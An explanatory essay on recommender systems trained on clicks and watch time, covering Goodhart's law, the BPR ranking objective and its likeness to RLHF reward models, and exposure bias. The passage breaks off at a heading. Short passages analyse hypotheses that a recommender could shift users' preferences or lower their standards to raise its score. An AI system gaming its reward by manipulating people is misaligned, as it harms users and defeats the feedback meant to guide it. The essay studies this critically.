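# Recommender systems trained on clicks and watch time as a warning for AI alignment

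## Implicit feedback and the lesson drawn from it

A recommender system is software that chooses and orders items for each user, such as the videos on a YouTube homepage, the posts in a Facebook feed or the films in Netflix's top row. Recommenders were the first machine-learning systems that companies trained on human feedback at very large scale. Most of that feedback was behaviour (clicks, purchases, minutes watched), which people produce whether or not they mean to express an opinion.

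Researchers in AI alignment, the field concerned with getting AI systems to do what people want, came to treat recommender systems as a warning. In the usual account, engineers built these systems to increase clicks or watch time, which were poor stand-ins for what users wanted, and the systems may have changed users in ways that raised those numbers further. Some of these researchers concluded that future systems should learn from judgements that people give deliberately. This account combines claims that need quite different evidence, and much of the confusion starts with the word "feedback".

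*Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (Stray, Halevy and colleagues, 2022), written partly by staff of Meta, Google and Spotify, describes a design that most large recommenders share. Moderation first removes items that break the platform's rules. A fast, crude filter then cuts the remaining pool, which can hold billions of items, to a few hundred or a few thousand candidates. A slower model scores each candidate, typically by combining weighted probabilities that the user will click, comment, share and so on with other signals, such as the credibility of the source. The system shows the user the highest-scoring items, often after a final step that breaks up runs of similar ones.

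If these systems have a problem, it starts with the score. Engineers say a system that ranks items by likely user reactions "optimizes for engagement". Stray and colleagues define engagement as behaviours that arise in normal use of a platform and that people think correlate with value to the user, the platform or someone else, so the definition includes a guess about value.

### From ratings to behaviour

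Early recommender systems relied on people's stated opinions. Resnick, Iacovou and colleagues (1994) built GroupLens, which let readers of Usenet discussion boards rate each article from 1 to 5. The software compared a reader's past ratings with everyone else's, then predicted that reader's score for a new article by giving more weight to ratings from people who had agreed with them before. Users were advised to give the rating they wished the system had predicted.

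Even quick ratings take effort. In an earlier trial at a Schlumberger research lab, endorsing an article meant opening a menu and a window, which took a few seconds, longer than moving on to the next article. The designers reduced this to a keystroke or a click, but the incentives were harder to fix. Readers who rate honestly get better predictions later, but readers can also wait for others to do the rating, so Resnick and colleagues expected too few ratings. Their four-person pilot in Minnesota had to drop a busy film newsgroup because nobody was willing to read a quarter of the day's posts. In a larger, seven-week trial, 250 users supplied 47,569 ratings, while the system issued more than 600,000 predictions (Konstan, 2001).

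Meanwhile the GroupLens software was already timing how long people spent on each article. The rating servers just didn't use the number yet.

Fourteen years later, *Collaborative Filtering for Implicit Feedback Datasets*, by Hu, Koren and Volinsky, described a television recommender that relied entirely on viewing records, because the researchers had no ratings and could not ask viewers anything. The paper helped establish the terms "explicit feedback" and "implicit feedback". Explicit feedback is a judgement a person gives on purpose, such as a star rating, a survey answer or a thumbs-up. Implicit feedback is behaviour that a system records as a by-product of use.

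Implicit feedback is abundant and takes no effort from the user. In a 2023 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan calculated that someone who watches TikTok for an hour a day over four years leaves records on more than half a million videos, assuming that videos average 20 seconds and half are skipped. He also quotes YouTube researchers who explained in 2016 that they trained on completed watches, rather than thumbs or surveys, because they had "orders of magnitude more" viewing history. People rarely give feedback deliberately. Participants who ran recommenders reported at a 2020 workshop that only one or two percent of their users ever adjusted a control (Stray 2021, *Beyond Engagement*).

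Netflix is the more interesting case because it had plenty of ratings. Gomez-Uribe and Hunt (2015), in *The Netflix Recommender System*, recall that when Netflix sent DVDs by post, a star rating was the main sign that a member had watched the disc. With streaming, the company could also see what each member played, when and on which device, and which recommendations they passed over. By then members had also given more than 10 billion ratings, and over half of them had rated more than 50 titles, according to MacRumors (2017). Netflix still demoted star ratings because they didn't match what members watched. Tubefilter's *Netflix Officially Ditches Its Star Ratings* (2017) reports an example from Todd Yellin, the company's vice-president of product, in which a member gives five stars to a documentary about unrest in Ukraine and three to the latest Adam Sandler film. The company found that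 such members watched the silly films more often. Yellin concluded that "the implicit signal of your behavior is more important".

Economists distinguish between revealed preference, which is what a person seems to want judging by their choices, and stated preference, which is what they say they want. Yellin sided with revealed preference, and he may have been right that it better predicts what someone will watch tonight. It is less clear that the star ratings were inaccurate, since a person can honestly give different answers to "how good is this film?" and "what do you feel like watching at ten on a Tuesday?"

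Netflix's own announcement, *Goodbye Stars, Hello Thumbs*, tends to support that reading. Members were confused about what the stars did. On shopping and review sites, people rate as reviewers and their ratings feed a public average, whereas people understood a thumb as an instruction to the recommender. Rating activity tripled in the tests. A badly posed question probably caused some of the gap between stated and revealed preference at Netflix.

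### What a click leaves out

Hu and colleagues acknowledged three weaknesses in the behavioural data they used. It contains almost no dislikes, because a viewer who skipped a show may hate it or may never have heard of it. It is noisy, because people buy gifts and fall asleep in front of the television. And more viewing does not necessarily mean a stronger preference, since someone may watch their favourite film once and a series they only quite like every week. Hu and colleagues therefore treated repeated viewing as stronger evidence that the viewer likes the show, but did not infer how much.

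Clicks also depend on what the recommender shows, since people can click only on what is in front of them and click more on whatever is in a prominent place. *Deep learning for recommender systems*, a 2021 paper by Steck, Baltrunas and colleagues at Netflix, describes how the company trains its recommender on actions that earlier recommendations helped to bring about. This feedback loop can amplify the original bias. Separating a title's own appeal from the recommender's influence is hard enough that Netflix data scientists worked with the researcher Guy Aridor on a model to do it, as Kellogg Insight's *What Lures Netflix Viewers?* (2026) reports.

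These are all measurement problems that a good statistician can reduce. A different problem arises when a recommender is trained to maximize the measurement itself.

In an invented example, a news app can show a thousand readers one of two headlines. A plain headline gets 100 clicks, and 90 of those readers are glad they read the article. A teasing one gets 150 clicks, and 50 are glad. A ranker that counts clicks picks the teasing headline, so clicks rise from 100 to 150 while the number of satisfied readers falls from 90 to 50. Writers then notice which headlines win and produce more of them, so clicks, which were a decent guide to value when nobody was competing for them, become a worse one.

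A click is a proxy, a measurable quantity that a system optimizes in place of what matters. Goodhart's law holds that a measure tends to stop being a good measure once people make it a target, as when teachers teach to the test. In news, Stray writes, clickbait "lives entirely in the difference between user value and user clicks". Lu, Zhang and colleagues found in *Quality Effects on User Preferences and Behaviors in Mobile News Streaming* that people who click on low-quality news are more likely to have a bad experience with it.

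Engagement is still a defensible choice because it provides a signal for every post. Narayanan points out that a company's larger goals, such as keeping people happy over the years, don't help an algorithm pick the next post for one person right now.

### Asking people instead

Developers of language models instead ask people for deliberate judgements. Their standard method for using these judgements in training is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which became prominent after a 2017 paper by researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind. People choose the better of two outputs, and developers use thousands of these comparison labels to train a second model, the reward model, to give the preferred output in each pair the higher score. The reward model can then score outputs that no person has looked at, and developers train the original system to produce outputs that score highly.

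The reward model stands in for the people, so it is also a proxy, and Goodhart's law applies to it as much as to clicks.

The two traditions share some methods. Recommender engineers have been learning from pairwise comparisons since at least 2009, when a method called Bayesian personalized ranking derived them from clicks. Some platforms also do something very like reward modelling. Facebook has asked a small share of its users whether particular posts were "worth your time", and YouTube has asked how satisfied people were with earlier recommendations. Engineers train a model on the answers to predict how everyone else would have answered, and can add the prediction to the ranking score. Stray and colleagues consider this promising, but caution that engineers have to keep checking the predictions against real answers.

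It is tempting to line all this up as behaviour on one side and deliberate judgement on the other. At least three separate distinctions are in play:

| Signal | Behaviour or statement? | Momentary or considered? | Who gives it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Click or swipe | Behaviour | Momentary | User |
| Watch time | Behaviour | Mostly momentary | User |
| Cancelling a subscription | Behaviour | Usually considered | User |
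| Thumbs-up | Statement | Momentary | User |
| Satisfaction survey | Statement | More considered | User |
| Paid comparison of two outputs | Statement | Considered, if the annotator takes the time | Paid annotator |

A thumbs-up fits the usual definition of explicit feedback, but a person can give one in half a second because something felt pleasant. Specialists classify it in different ways. Steck and colleagues list thumbs as explicit feedback, in contrast to plays and clicks, while Stray and colleagues count them among the behavioural signals, as a kind that designers created for giving feedback.

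A lot of the case against implicit feedback is really a case against momentary feedback. Narayanan objects that it draws on fast, automatic reactions and bypasses deliberation. His example is a TikTok user who swipes past a doctor's reminder about flu shots because she doesn't look like the stereotype of a medical expert, then lingers on an angry video and regrets it later. That seems right about swipes. It does not carry over to someone who cancels a subscription after six disappointing months, which is also behaviour, and which may express a more settled judgement than any survey. (It is a slow and blunt signal, of course. Nobody can tell from a cancellation which video was to blame.)

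Surveys are also flawed, because people tire of them, those who answer differ from those who don't, and some give answers that make them look good. Paying people produces more answers, but it matters whether they are the people affected. Stray proposed paying a panel of users to answer questions about their own feeds, whereas a paid annotator usually judges material meant for someone else and isn't affected by the result. Stray and colleagues add that annotation is expensive, can be noisy and inconsistent, and has biases that depend on who the raters are.

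### The claims to test

With those terms in place, the warning from recommenders comes apart into three claims:

1. Engagement is a poor proxy for what users want.
2. Recommenders gain by changing their users.
3. Deliberate comparison labels avoid both faults.

Testing the claim about the proxy requires both clicks and considered answers from the same people about the same items. If ranking by each produces different feeds, that difference alone doesn't establish which signal is mistaken, as the Netflix stars showed, so it helps to have outcomes that people who favor either signal would accept. Narayanan mentions one such outcome, long-term engagement. Facebook found that sending more notifications raised engagement in the short term but lowered it over a year, so short-term engagement was a poor guide even to the company's own long-term number.

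The claim that recommender systems change their users is much stronger than the proxy claim, though people often move from one to the other without noticing. Clickbait can work on preferences readers already have, whereas the stronger claim requires a preference shift, meaning a change in what a user wants that results from what the system showed them. Stuart Russell made the best-known version of the argument in *Human Compatible* (2019), that a system rewarded for clicks can do better by making its users more predictable. Theory and simulation can establish that this strategy would raise the system's score, but only experiments that randomly assign real people to different feeds can establish that feeds do shift preferences. Even then, someone has to show that the shift raised the score and that training favoured it for that reason. A narrowing click history is weak evidence of a preference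 shift, because a feed that offers only cooking videos will collect only cooking clicks, even from someone who still loves chess.

The direct test of deliberate labels would be to train the same system once on behaviour and once on comparisons, then see which version leaves people better off on a measure that neither was trained on. The test would also have to check whether the labels open a new way to cheat. Stray, arguing for paid panels, suggested that engineers might use reinforcement learning to find what makes a user answer the survey question more positively. The system could do that by improving the feed or, in principle, by lowering the user's standards. An annotator who compares two answers and moves on to the next pair is harder to change, because the system has so little time with them, but an answer can still charm them within a minute.

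## How clicks are turned into pairwise preferences

To rank a shop's whole catalogue for a customer, an engineer needs examples of items the customer likes and items they like less. Behavioural records contain almost no dislikes, so engineers usually treat the items the customer didn't touch as the less-liked ones.

Bayesian personalized ranking (BPR) is the best-known method for turning clicks into pairwise preferences. In *BPR* (2012, first presented at a conference in 2009), Rendle, Freudenthaler and colleagues showed how to turn purchases, views or clicks into a huge number of statements like "this user prefers this item to that one". Milogradskii, Lashinin and colleagues counted 6,624 citations of the paper by May 2024 in *Revisiting BPR* (2024), and *Towards Reliable Negative Sampling for Recommendation with Implicit Feedback via In-Community Popularity* (2026) still describes BPR's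 formula as a widely adopted training objective.

BPR also uses almost the same formula as the reward models in RLHF, so it is useful for studying how clicks differ from deliberate comparisons.

### The trouble with zeros

Before BPR, the common approach was to make a table with a row for each user and a column for each item, enter 1 where the user had interacted with the item and 0 everywhere else, and train a model to predict the entries. The zeros include both items the user doesn't want and items the user would like but hasn't come across yet, which are the ones a recommender is meant to find.

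Training on this table teaches the model to rank untouched items last, including the user's future favourites. A model flexible enough to fit the table exactly would give every untouched item a score of 0, so it couldn't rank them against each other. According to Rendle and colleagues, such models produce useful rankings only because engineers stop them from fitting it exactly, for example with regularization, a penalty on large parameter values.

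BPR replaces the table with triples (u, i, j), in which user u clicked item i but not item j. It assumes that u prefers i to j. It forms no triples from two items that the user clicked, or from two that the user didn't click. The training data therefore rank unclicked items below clicked ones, but don't specify how far below or how the unclicked items compare with each other. The model infers the order of the unclicked items from other people's behaviour.

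The case against zeros has held up less well than BPR itself. In 2008, Hu and colleagues had already given the zeros less weight than the ones. Rendle, Zhang and colleagues (2021) returned to this method in *Revisiting the Performance of iALS on Item Recommendation Benchmarks* and carefully tuned it by hand. Their team included BPR's first author and Yehuda Koren, who had helped invent the weighted zeros. On four benchmarks where others had reported poor results for the method, it beat every competitor's published score on at least half of the measures, including scores from methods designed for ranking. The weight must be chosen well, because the model predicts 1 for everything if the zeros have no weight and 0 for everything if their weight is enormous.

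So pairs are not obviously better than well-weighted zeros. Both approaches count silence as evidence against an item.

### Deriving the objective

A BPR model gives each user and item a score, $x_{ui}$, and turns the gap between two scores into the probability that the user prefers one item to the other:

$$p(i >_u j) = \sigma(x_{ui} - x_{uj}), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The logistic sigmoid σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. A score gap of zero gives a probability of 50%, a gap of 2 gives 88% and a gap of −2 gives 12%. Since every item has a single score for each user, the predicted preferences can't be circular, with A preferred to B, B to C and C to A.

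The "Bayesian" in the name refers to how Rendle and colleagues arrived at the objective. They look for the parameters Θ that are most probable given the users' preferences. By Bayes's rule, that probability is proportional to the probability of the preferences given Θ, multiplied by the prior probability of Θ. They then assume that users act independently of one another, and that each user's preference within one pair is independent of the same user's preference in every other pair. This lets them write the probability of all the preferences as a long product of σ terms, one for each triple. For the prior, they assume that the parameters follow a normal distribution centred on zero, so large values are unlikely. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum and the prior into a penalty:

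$$\text{BPR-Opt} = \sum_{(u,i,j)} \ln \sigma(x_{ui} - x_{uj}) - \lambda \lVert\Theta\rVert^2$$

Training makes this quantity as large as possible. Many later papers flip the sign and minimize it as a loss.

The sum is closely related to a standard measure of ranking quality, the area under the ROC curve (AUC). For one user, AUC is the share of pairs, each made of one touched and one untouched item, in which the touched item has the higher score. Random guessing gets 0.5 and a perfect ranking gets 1. AUC is a poor training target because it counts each pair as either right or wrong, so a small change in the scores usually leaves it unchanged and gives the training algorithm no direction for improvement. The logarithm of σ provides that direction because it rises smoothly as the gap between the two scores widens. Another difference is that AUC averages over users, whereas BPR counts every triple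 once, so in a large catalogue a customer with 200 purchases has roughly ten times as much influence on BPR as a customer with 20.

BPR does not specify how to compute the scores. The usual choice is matrix factorization, which represents each user by a short list of numbers $w_u$ and each item by a list $h_i$ of the same length. The model computes the score by multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. Nobody assigns meanings to the entries in advance, but after training one of them may correspond to something recognizable, such as how violent a film is. All users share the same item lists, so one person's click also changes an item's score for other people.

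The remaining difficulty is the number of triples. One of the paper's datasets, from the online shop Rossmann, has 10,000 customers, 4,000 items and 426,612 purchases, which yield about 1.7 billion triples. Adding all of them up before every adjustment would take far too long. Going through the data one customer at a time also works badly, because it produces long runs of nearly identical updates. Rendle and colleagues instead draw one triple at random, adjust the parameters slightly, put the triple back and draw again. They found that training usually settles after a number of steps proportional to the number of purchases, so most triples never come up. Each step applies this rule:

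$$\Theta \leftarrow \Theta + \alpha\left[\bigl(1-\sigma(x_{ui}-x_{uj})\bigr)\,\frac{\partial (x_{ui}-x_{uj})}{\partial \Theta} - \lambda\Theta\right]$$

Here α is the step size. The factor 1 − σ is the probability that the model gave to the wrong order, so a triple that the model already gets right with confidence changes almost nothing. The last term pulls the parameters toward zero. (The paper prints a plus sign in front of it, which would push them away from zero. That is a misprint.)

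### One update by hand

Suppose a user has $w_u$ = (1.0, 0.5), a touched item has $h_i$ = (0.2, 0.4) and an untouched item has $h_j$ = (0.6, 0.2). The touched item's score is 1.0 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.40 and the untouched item's is 0.70, a gap of −0.30, so the model ranks them in the opposite order to the one BPR assumes is right. The model gives BPR's order a probability of σ(−0.30) = 0.426, so the factor 1 − σ is 0.574. With a step size of 0.1 and no regularization, each parameter changes by 0.0574 times the derivative of the score gap with respect to that parameter.

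That derivative is $h_i - h_j$ for the user's list, $w_u$ for the touched item's list, and $-w_u$ for the untouched item's list. The step therefore moves the touched item toward the user and the untouched item away, and shifts the user toward the touched item and away from the untouched one.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| User, $w_u$ | (1.000, 0.500) | (0.977, 0.511) |
| Touched item, $h_i$ | (0.200, 0.400) | (0.257, 0.429) |
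| Untouched item, $h_j$ | (0.600, 0.200) | (0.543, 0.171) |
| Score of touched item | 0.40 | 0.47 |
| Score of untouched item | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| Gap | −0.30 | −0.15 |

A single step closes about half of the gap.

The user may have seen item j, read the description and decided against it, or the site may never have shown it to them. Both histories produce the same triple and the same numbers in the table, because the rule has no input for whether the user saw j.

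The update also affects other users. For a second user whose list is still (1.0, 0.5), the score of item j has dropped from 0.70 to 0.63, even though that user has done nothing. If they later click j, that click will push its score back up, but they can click it only if the site shows it to them.

### What the original experiments measured

Rendle and colleagues tested BPR on the Rossmann purchases and on a sample of Netflix data with 10,000 users, 5,000 films and 565,738 ratings. For each user they hid one item, trained on the rest, and measured how often the model scored the hidden item above items the user had never touched. They did this ten times with different hidden items. They trained the same matrix factorization model with BPR, with weighted zeros, and with singular value decomposition, a classical technique that fits the table as closely as possible. They also trained a model based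 on similarities between items, once with BPR and once with a standard similarity formula.

The BPR versions did best on both datasets. On Netflix, BPR with 8 numbers per user and item roughly matched weighted zeros with 128. The classical technique got worse as it used more numbers per user and item, because it fitted the zeros too closely. The team calculated that no single ranking shown to all Netflix users could score above about 0.88, even one designed using the hidden answers. Even the plain similarity formula scored higher than that limit.

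The BPR paper used Netflix ratings with the stars removed, to imitate a system that records only behaviour. A film that someone had watched and given one star therefore counted as preferred to every film they hadn't rated. The test followed the same rule, so a model scored better if it ranked a held-out one-star film near the top. The experiments show that BPR is good at predicting which film a person will rate next, but they don't test whether the person will like it.

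That predictive result has held up. Milogradskii and colleagues reproduced it on Netflix data and found that some popular open-source versions of BPR performed up to 50% worse than the original because programmers had changed or dropped parts of it. Several later methods may therefore have beaten a faulty version of BPR. With careful tuning, BPR outscored a neural network by 10% on a large dataset of song listening, though it lost clearly to EASE, a simple linear model. On Yelp reviews, it beat every other method they tried. All of these comparisons also score methods on how well they predict held-out behaviour.

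### The same formula in a reward model

In 1952 the statisticians Bradley and Terry proposed a model for contests between two competitors. Each competitor has a hidden strength s, and the chance that a beats b is

$$\frac{e^{s_a}}{e^{s_a}+e^{s_b}} = \sigma(s_a - s_b)$$

Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by $e^{s_a}$ gives the right-hand side. Chess ratings rest on the same idea. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, used this model to train a reward model on people's choices between pairs of short video clips, and it remains the starting point for training language models on preferences, for example in *TLRS-DPO* (2026). For a prompt q, a preferred response a and a rejected response b, the loss for one comparison sits next to BPR's like this:

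$$\text{Reward model: } -\ln\sigma\bigl(r(q,a)-r(q,b)\bigr) \qquad\quad \text{BPR: } -\ln\sigma\bigl(x_{ui}-x_{uj}\bigr)$$

Replace the prompt with a user and the responses with items, and the two are the same function. An engineer could train either model with the other's code. What differs is how the data came about:

| | BPR | Reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Why the winner won | The user touched it | A person chose it over the loser |
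| Why the loser lost | The user did not touch it, for any reason | The same person looked at it and chose the other |
| Ties | Not possible | Allowed in the 2017 work |
| "I can't compare these" | Not possible | Allowed in the 2017 work |
| Comparisons from one human act | Almost as many as there are items | One |
| Whose taste the score describes | That user's | Usually a pool of annotators |

Christiano and colleagues split a tie evenly between the two clips and threw out any pair that a person couldn't compare. They also assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, since even attentive people sometimes press the wrong button. BPR's original formula doesn't include a rate of random answers, so a mistaken click counts in full.

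The average customer in the Rossmann dataset bought about 43 of the 4,000 items, so each purchase generates nearly 4,000 comparisons, one with each item the customer didn't buy. If a purchase was a present for somebody else, it makes all of these comparisons wrong about the buyer's own taste. The dataset's 1.7 billion inferred preferences come from fewer than half a million purchases.

The last row of the table favours BPR, whose scores describe the person who will get the recommendations.

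Both methods also learn only from differences between scores, so adding 10 to every score changes nothing. No score marks the point below which a person would rather have nothing. A model can learn that someone prefers one gossip video to another without learning whether they would rather have gone to bed. Similarly, a reward model trained only on comparisons can't distinguish a pair of good answers from a pair of bad ones if the gap within each pair is the same.

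Recent work also trains recommenders with direct preference optimization (DPO), a method for training a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. DPO scores a response by the logarithm of how much more likely the trained model is to produce it than the original model was, multiplied by a constant. Chen, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *On Softmax Direct Preference Optimization for Recommendation*, point out that DPO can be seen as a special form of BPR. Their system puts a user's history into a prompt, treats the title of the next item the user chose as the preferred response, and uses other titles picked at random as the rejected responses. *On Negative-aware Preference Optimization for Recommendation* (2025) also applies DPO to recommenders. People associate DPO with asking for judgements, but it also works with assumed ones, so any advantage of deliberate comparisons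 must come from asking people rather than from the formula.

### What BPR takes for granted

The method relies mainly on the assumption that users prefer the items they click to the ones they don't. This can be wrong about either item in a pair, because the user may regret the click or may never have seen the item they supposedly rejected. The method also assumes that pairs are independent, which is false whenever one action creates thousands of them, as in the gift example.

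BPR also assumes that a user's tastes don't change. It fits one list of numbers to each user's whole history, without using the dates of clicks. It treats someone who gave up crime novels for poetry last year the same as someone who has always read both.

A basic Bayesian Personalized Ranking (BPR) model is trained to fit users' past choices. It cannot represent a shift in preferences, and its objective has no term for what users will do after they see the ranking. This matters for the claim that recommenders gain by changing their users, because a system that aimed to change them would need an objective that rewards their later behaviour. If a site that uses BPR does narrow people's tastes, the more likely cause is the feedback loop that forms when the site retrains on the clicks its own recommendations received.

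### Items nobody saw

Exposure bias is the error of treating items a user never saw as items they didn't want. Damak, Khenissi and Nasraoui (2021), in *Debiased Explainable Pairwise Ranking from Implicit Feedback*, explain that systems like BPR rely on the implicit assumption that users were equally likely to see every item, which can't be true in a catalogue too large for anyone to browse. The error mainly affects unpopular items.

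Suppose a site has 1,000 users and 1,000 items, and every user has clicked ten items. Only 20 users have seen item A, and 10 of them clicked it. All 1,000 have seen item B, and 100 of them clicked it. Users who saw A were therefore five times as likely to click it as users who saw B were to click B. In BPR's triples, each click counts as a win for the clicked item over each of the 990 items that user didn't click. Each user who didn't click an item gives it ten losses, one for each item they did click. Item A therefore has 9,900 wins and 9,900 losses, while item B has 99,000 wins and 9,000 losses. The training data make B look far better, so a site that ranks items by the result will keep showing B. *Rethinking Popularity Bias in Collaborative Filtering via Analytical Vector Decomposition* (2025) connects this kind of bias to the geometry of the update, which keeps pulling users' lists toward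 items they have already interacted with.

The standard correction, inverse propensity scoring, divides each click by the probability that the user saw the item. If item A had a 2% chance of being shown to any given user and item B was shown to everyone, A's 10 clicks count as 500 and B's 100 clicks count as 100, which gives the correct ratio of 5 to 1 in A's favor. The correction also makes the estimate noisier, because one accidental click on A now counts as 50.

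The bigger problem is that researchers often don't know the probabilities. Damak and colleagues, who built a correction of this kind into a version of BPR, report that two earlier studies estimated them from each item's popularity. On the invented site, the simplest version of that estimate would give B a probability of 1 and A 0.1. The corrected counts would then tie at 100 each, because popularity is itself a count of clicks and mixes an item's appeal with its exposure. *Debiasing Sequential Recommendation with Time-aware Inverse Propensity Scoring* (2026) instead trains a separate model to estimate who saw what and when. Part of its training data is invented too, because whenever a user interacted with one item, the method assumes that the user had also been exposed to a similar item and to a popular one. The method therefore still relies on a guess about exposure, though possibly a better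 one than BPR's.

The original assumption, that people dislike the items they haven't seen, fails more often on some platforms than on others. *Evidence Before Sampling* (Rajpal, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) uses two public datasets that record what people saw. KuaiRec, from the Chinese video app Kuaishou, covers 1,411 users who saw almost all of 3,327 videos, and 34.5% of the outcomes in the training data were positive. A system that treated a random unseen video as a dislike would have been wrong about one time in three. In MIND, from Microsoft News, readers clicked on 4.13% of the articles they saw, so the same assumption would have failed about one time in 25. Letting a short video play takes less commitment than opening an article, which probably explains part of the difference.

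Platforms can avoid much of the guesswork because they know what they displayed. Rendle (2021), in *Item Recommendation from Implicit Feedback*, notes that engineers can train the final ranking stage on records of what users saw and clicked. The filter that picks the candidates has to cover the whole catalogue, so engineers must also decide how to treat items that have no such record. Exposure bias therefore mostly affects which items reach the ranking stage.

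Displaying an item doesn't guarantee that anyone looked at it, so researchers who tracked people's eyes on search pages proposed comparing a click only with results the person had probably read. A click on the best of five dull options also means something different from a click on the best of five good ones. *A Non-Parametric Choice Model That Learns How Users Choose Between Recommended Options* (2025) describes a model that learns from choices among the recommended options. The paper tests the model's robustness by changing how often a small group of items appears, or what they appear alongside, and checking whether the model ranks those items differently. The ranking would stay the same if the model had separated taste from exposure. In the experiments, uneven exposure and uneven competition could still affect the preferences such models inferred.

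### Choosing better losers

Much of the later work on BPR concerns the more practical question of how to pick item j. Rendle identifies two weaknesses in picking it at random. Most random items are easy to rule out, so the updates are close to zero and training is slow. Random picking also optimizes AUC, which rises as much when a good item moves from position 1,000 to 991 as when it moves from 10 to 1, although hardly anyone scrolls to position 991.

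One remedy is to choose losing items that the model currently scores highly, because it learns the most from those. Rendle and Freudenthaler proposed an adaptive method of this kind in 2014. When Milogradskii and colleagues added it to BPR, a standard measure of ranking quality that gives more weight to the top of the list rose from 0.388 to 0.401 on film ratings and from 0.313 to 0.329 on songs. Training on the films took 85 passes through the data, down from 350. *Diversity-Augmented Negative Sampling for Implicit Collaborative Filtering* (2025) describes a simpler variant, which randomly draws a few items the user hasn't interacted with and uses the one with the highest score.

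If the model is any good, the untouched item with the highest score is also the one the user is most likely to want. Using high-scoring untouched items as the losers teaches the model fastest, but it also tends to pick false negatives, which are items the user would have liked.

Recent papers try to get around the problem. *Towards Reliable Negative Sampling for Recommendation with Implicit Feedback via In-Community Popularity* uses an item's popularity among similar users to find more reliable losers. This is plausible, since a user is more likely to have seen and passed over an item that is popular in their own circle. *Correct and Weight* (2026) treats the untouched items as a mixture of ones the user would like and ones they wouldn't. If, say, a tenth are items the user would like, and liked items resemble the ones the user has touched, one can subtract that tenth statistically and train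 against the rest. The method also penalizes the model less for mistakes about doubtful losers. But one can't determine the right share from the click log, and KuaiRec and MIND suggest that it varies a great deal.

Other repairs change only the arithmetic. Some ranking methods use an item's position in the full catalogue, which takes a lot of computation to find, so engineers estimate it from a sample. If two of 100 sampled films score higher than the one the user watched, that film ranks third in the sample, but its position in a catalogue of 20,000 is more likely to be around 401. Subbiah, Rendle and Aggarwal (2024), in *Improved Estimation of Ranks for Learning Item Recommenders with Negative Sampling*, found that scaling up the estimate in this way improved recommendations, most of all when the sample was small, although the correction still treats every unwatched film as less preferred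 than the watched one.

Rajpal and colleagues took the rarer step of checking whether the assumed losers really were losers. They used 10,000 customer-support conversations at Intuit, a software company, in which agents had offered some of nine products. The company had recorded whether each customer bought within 30 days. The researchers derived rules from these outcomes and used them to pick likely refusals. One rule was that customers with low balances and low deposits rarely buy a particular product. Of the picks that passed all their statistical checks, 94.9% were correct when tested on outcomes they had set aside.

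A recommender was then trained on such picks. With four assumed refusals for every purchase, picking the refusals by the rules worked better than picking them at random, scoring 0.581 against 0.517 on a measure of how well the recommender identified purchases. With two, random picking scored slightly higher, at 0.591 against 0.584, and its score was the best in the comparison. A recommender can evidently predict purchases well while learning from a fair number of refusals that never happened, so its accuracy is weak evidence that the assumed preferences were true.

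## Studies comparing what people click with what they say they prefer

Finding out whether people were glad they clicked requires asking them or a judge. Researchers have done this for search results, tweets, news articles and whole feeds. How much the answers differ from the clicks depends on what people were doing at the time and how the question was worded.

### Clicks on search results

Search is the easiest case, because people usually know what a good result would be when they search for something. In *Accurately Interpreting Clickthrough Data as Implicit Feedback*, Joachims, Granka and colleagues (2005) tracked students' eyes as they used Google for ten tasks, such as naming the discoverer of the first modern antibiotic or finding the homepage of Michael Jordan, the statistician. They got usable eye recordings from 29 of 34 students in the first round and 16 of 22 in the second. Of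 those 16, six saw Google's normal results, five saw the top two results swapped, and five saw the whole page in reverse order. None of the students suspected that the results had been changed.

Five judges who had not taken part in the searches then ranked the results by how promising the titles and snippets looked. They saw the results in shuffled order so that Google's ranking couldn't influence them. When two judges both had a preference between two results, they agreed 89.5% of the time. That is a rough upper limit on how accurately any method can infer preferences from clicks, since even people who compare results deliberately disagree about one time in ten.

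The simplest way to use a click is to count it as an endorsement of the page. Joachims and colleagues found two problems with this. The students looked at the top two results about equally often but clicked the top one far more. Google might simply have put the better result first, so the researchers checked the cases in which the judges preferred the second result. Students who clicked only one of the two still chose the top one in 5 cases out of 7 on normal pages, and in 10 out of 17 on swapped pages. The researchers call this trust bias, because the students seemed to rely on Google's ordering over their own reading. These are small numbers, but position also matters on a much larger scale. Moehring (2023), in *Personalized Rankings and User Engagement*, estimated that moving a post from second place to first in Reddit's largest politics forum raised the number of comments it received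 by 43.6%. (Moehring's model attributes this to more people seeing the post, rather than to trust.)

The other problem is quality bias. Students chose the best of the results they had read, even when none were very good. Those who saw the reversed pages clicked on worse results, with an average rank of 3.27 in the judges' ordering, compared with 2.67 on the other pages.

Both biases matter less if a click counts only as a comparison. Suppose someone clicks results 1, 3 and 5 on a page. People mostly read from the top down, so this person probably saw result 2 and passed over it before clicking result 3. It is reasonable to infer that they preferred 3 to 2, and 5 to both 2 and 4. It is not reasonable to infer anything about result 6, which they may never have read, although BPR would count it as a loser. Joachims and colleagues tested this rule and four others by checking how often the inferred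 preferences matched the judges':

| Rule | First round | Reversed pages, second round |
|---|---|---|
| A clicked result beats every skipped result above it | 80.8% | 83.0% |
| The last result clicked beats every skipped result above it | 83.1% | 84.6% |
| A clicked result beats a skipped result just above it | 82.3% | 79.5% |
| A clicked result beats an unclicked result just below it | 84.1% | 70.0% |
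| A later click beats an earlier click | 67.2% | 28.6% |

Guessing would match the judges half the time. The rule about the result just below the click did best in the first round, but it mostly reproduces Google's own order. Someone who blindly clicked the top result every time would make that rule right 62.4% of the time. The rules about skipped results above the click held up even on reversed pages, because they only use cases in which a person overruled the ranking. (The figure of 28.6% comes from very few pairs and could be off by more than 25 points.)

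In the second round, the judges also read the pages behind the links. Agreement with the clicks was about three points lower on average than for the snippets, a difference too small to be sure of in a study this size. One would expect a drop if some snippets made their pages look better than they were.

So clicks are misleading as absolute scores but fairly good as comparisons, at least among students looking things up, which is encouraging for anyone who wants to learn from behaviour. But the students and the judges both wanted to find the answer, and nobody had to choose between that answer and something more tempting, such as a celebrity scandal. People scrolling through a social media feed aren't trying to answer a question, and they may want something in the moment that they would turn down on reflection. Better rules for interpreting skipped results wouldn't help in that case, because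 the click can already be an accurate record of what the person wanted in the moment.

### How longer sessions can leave people worse off

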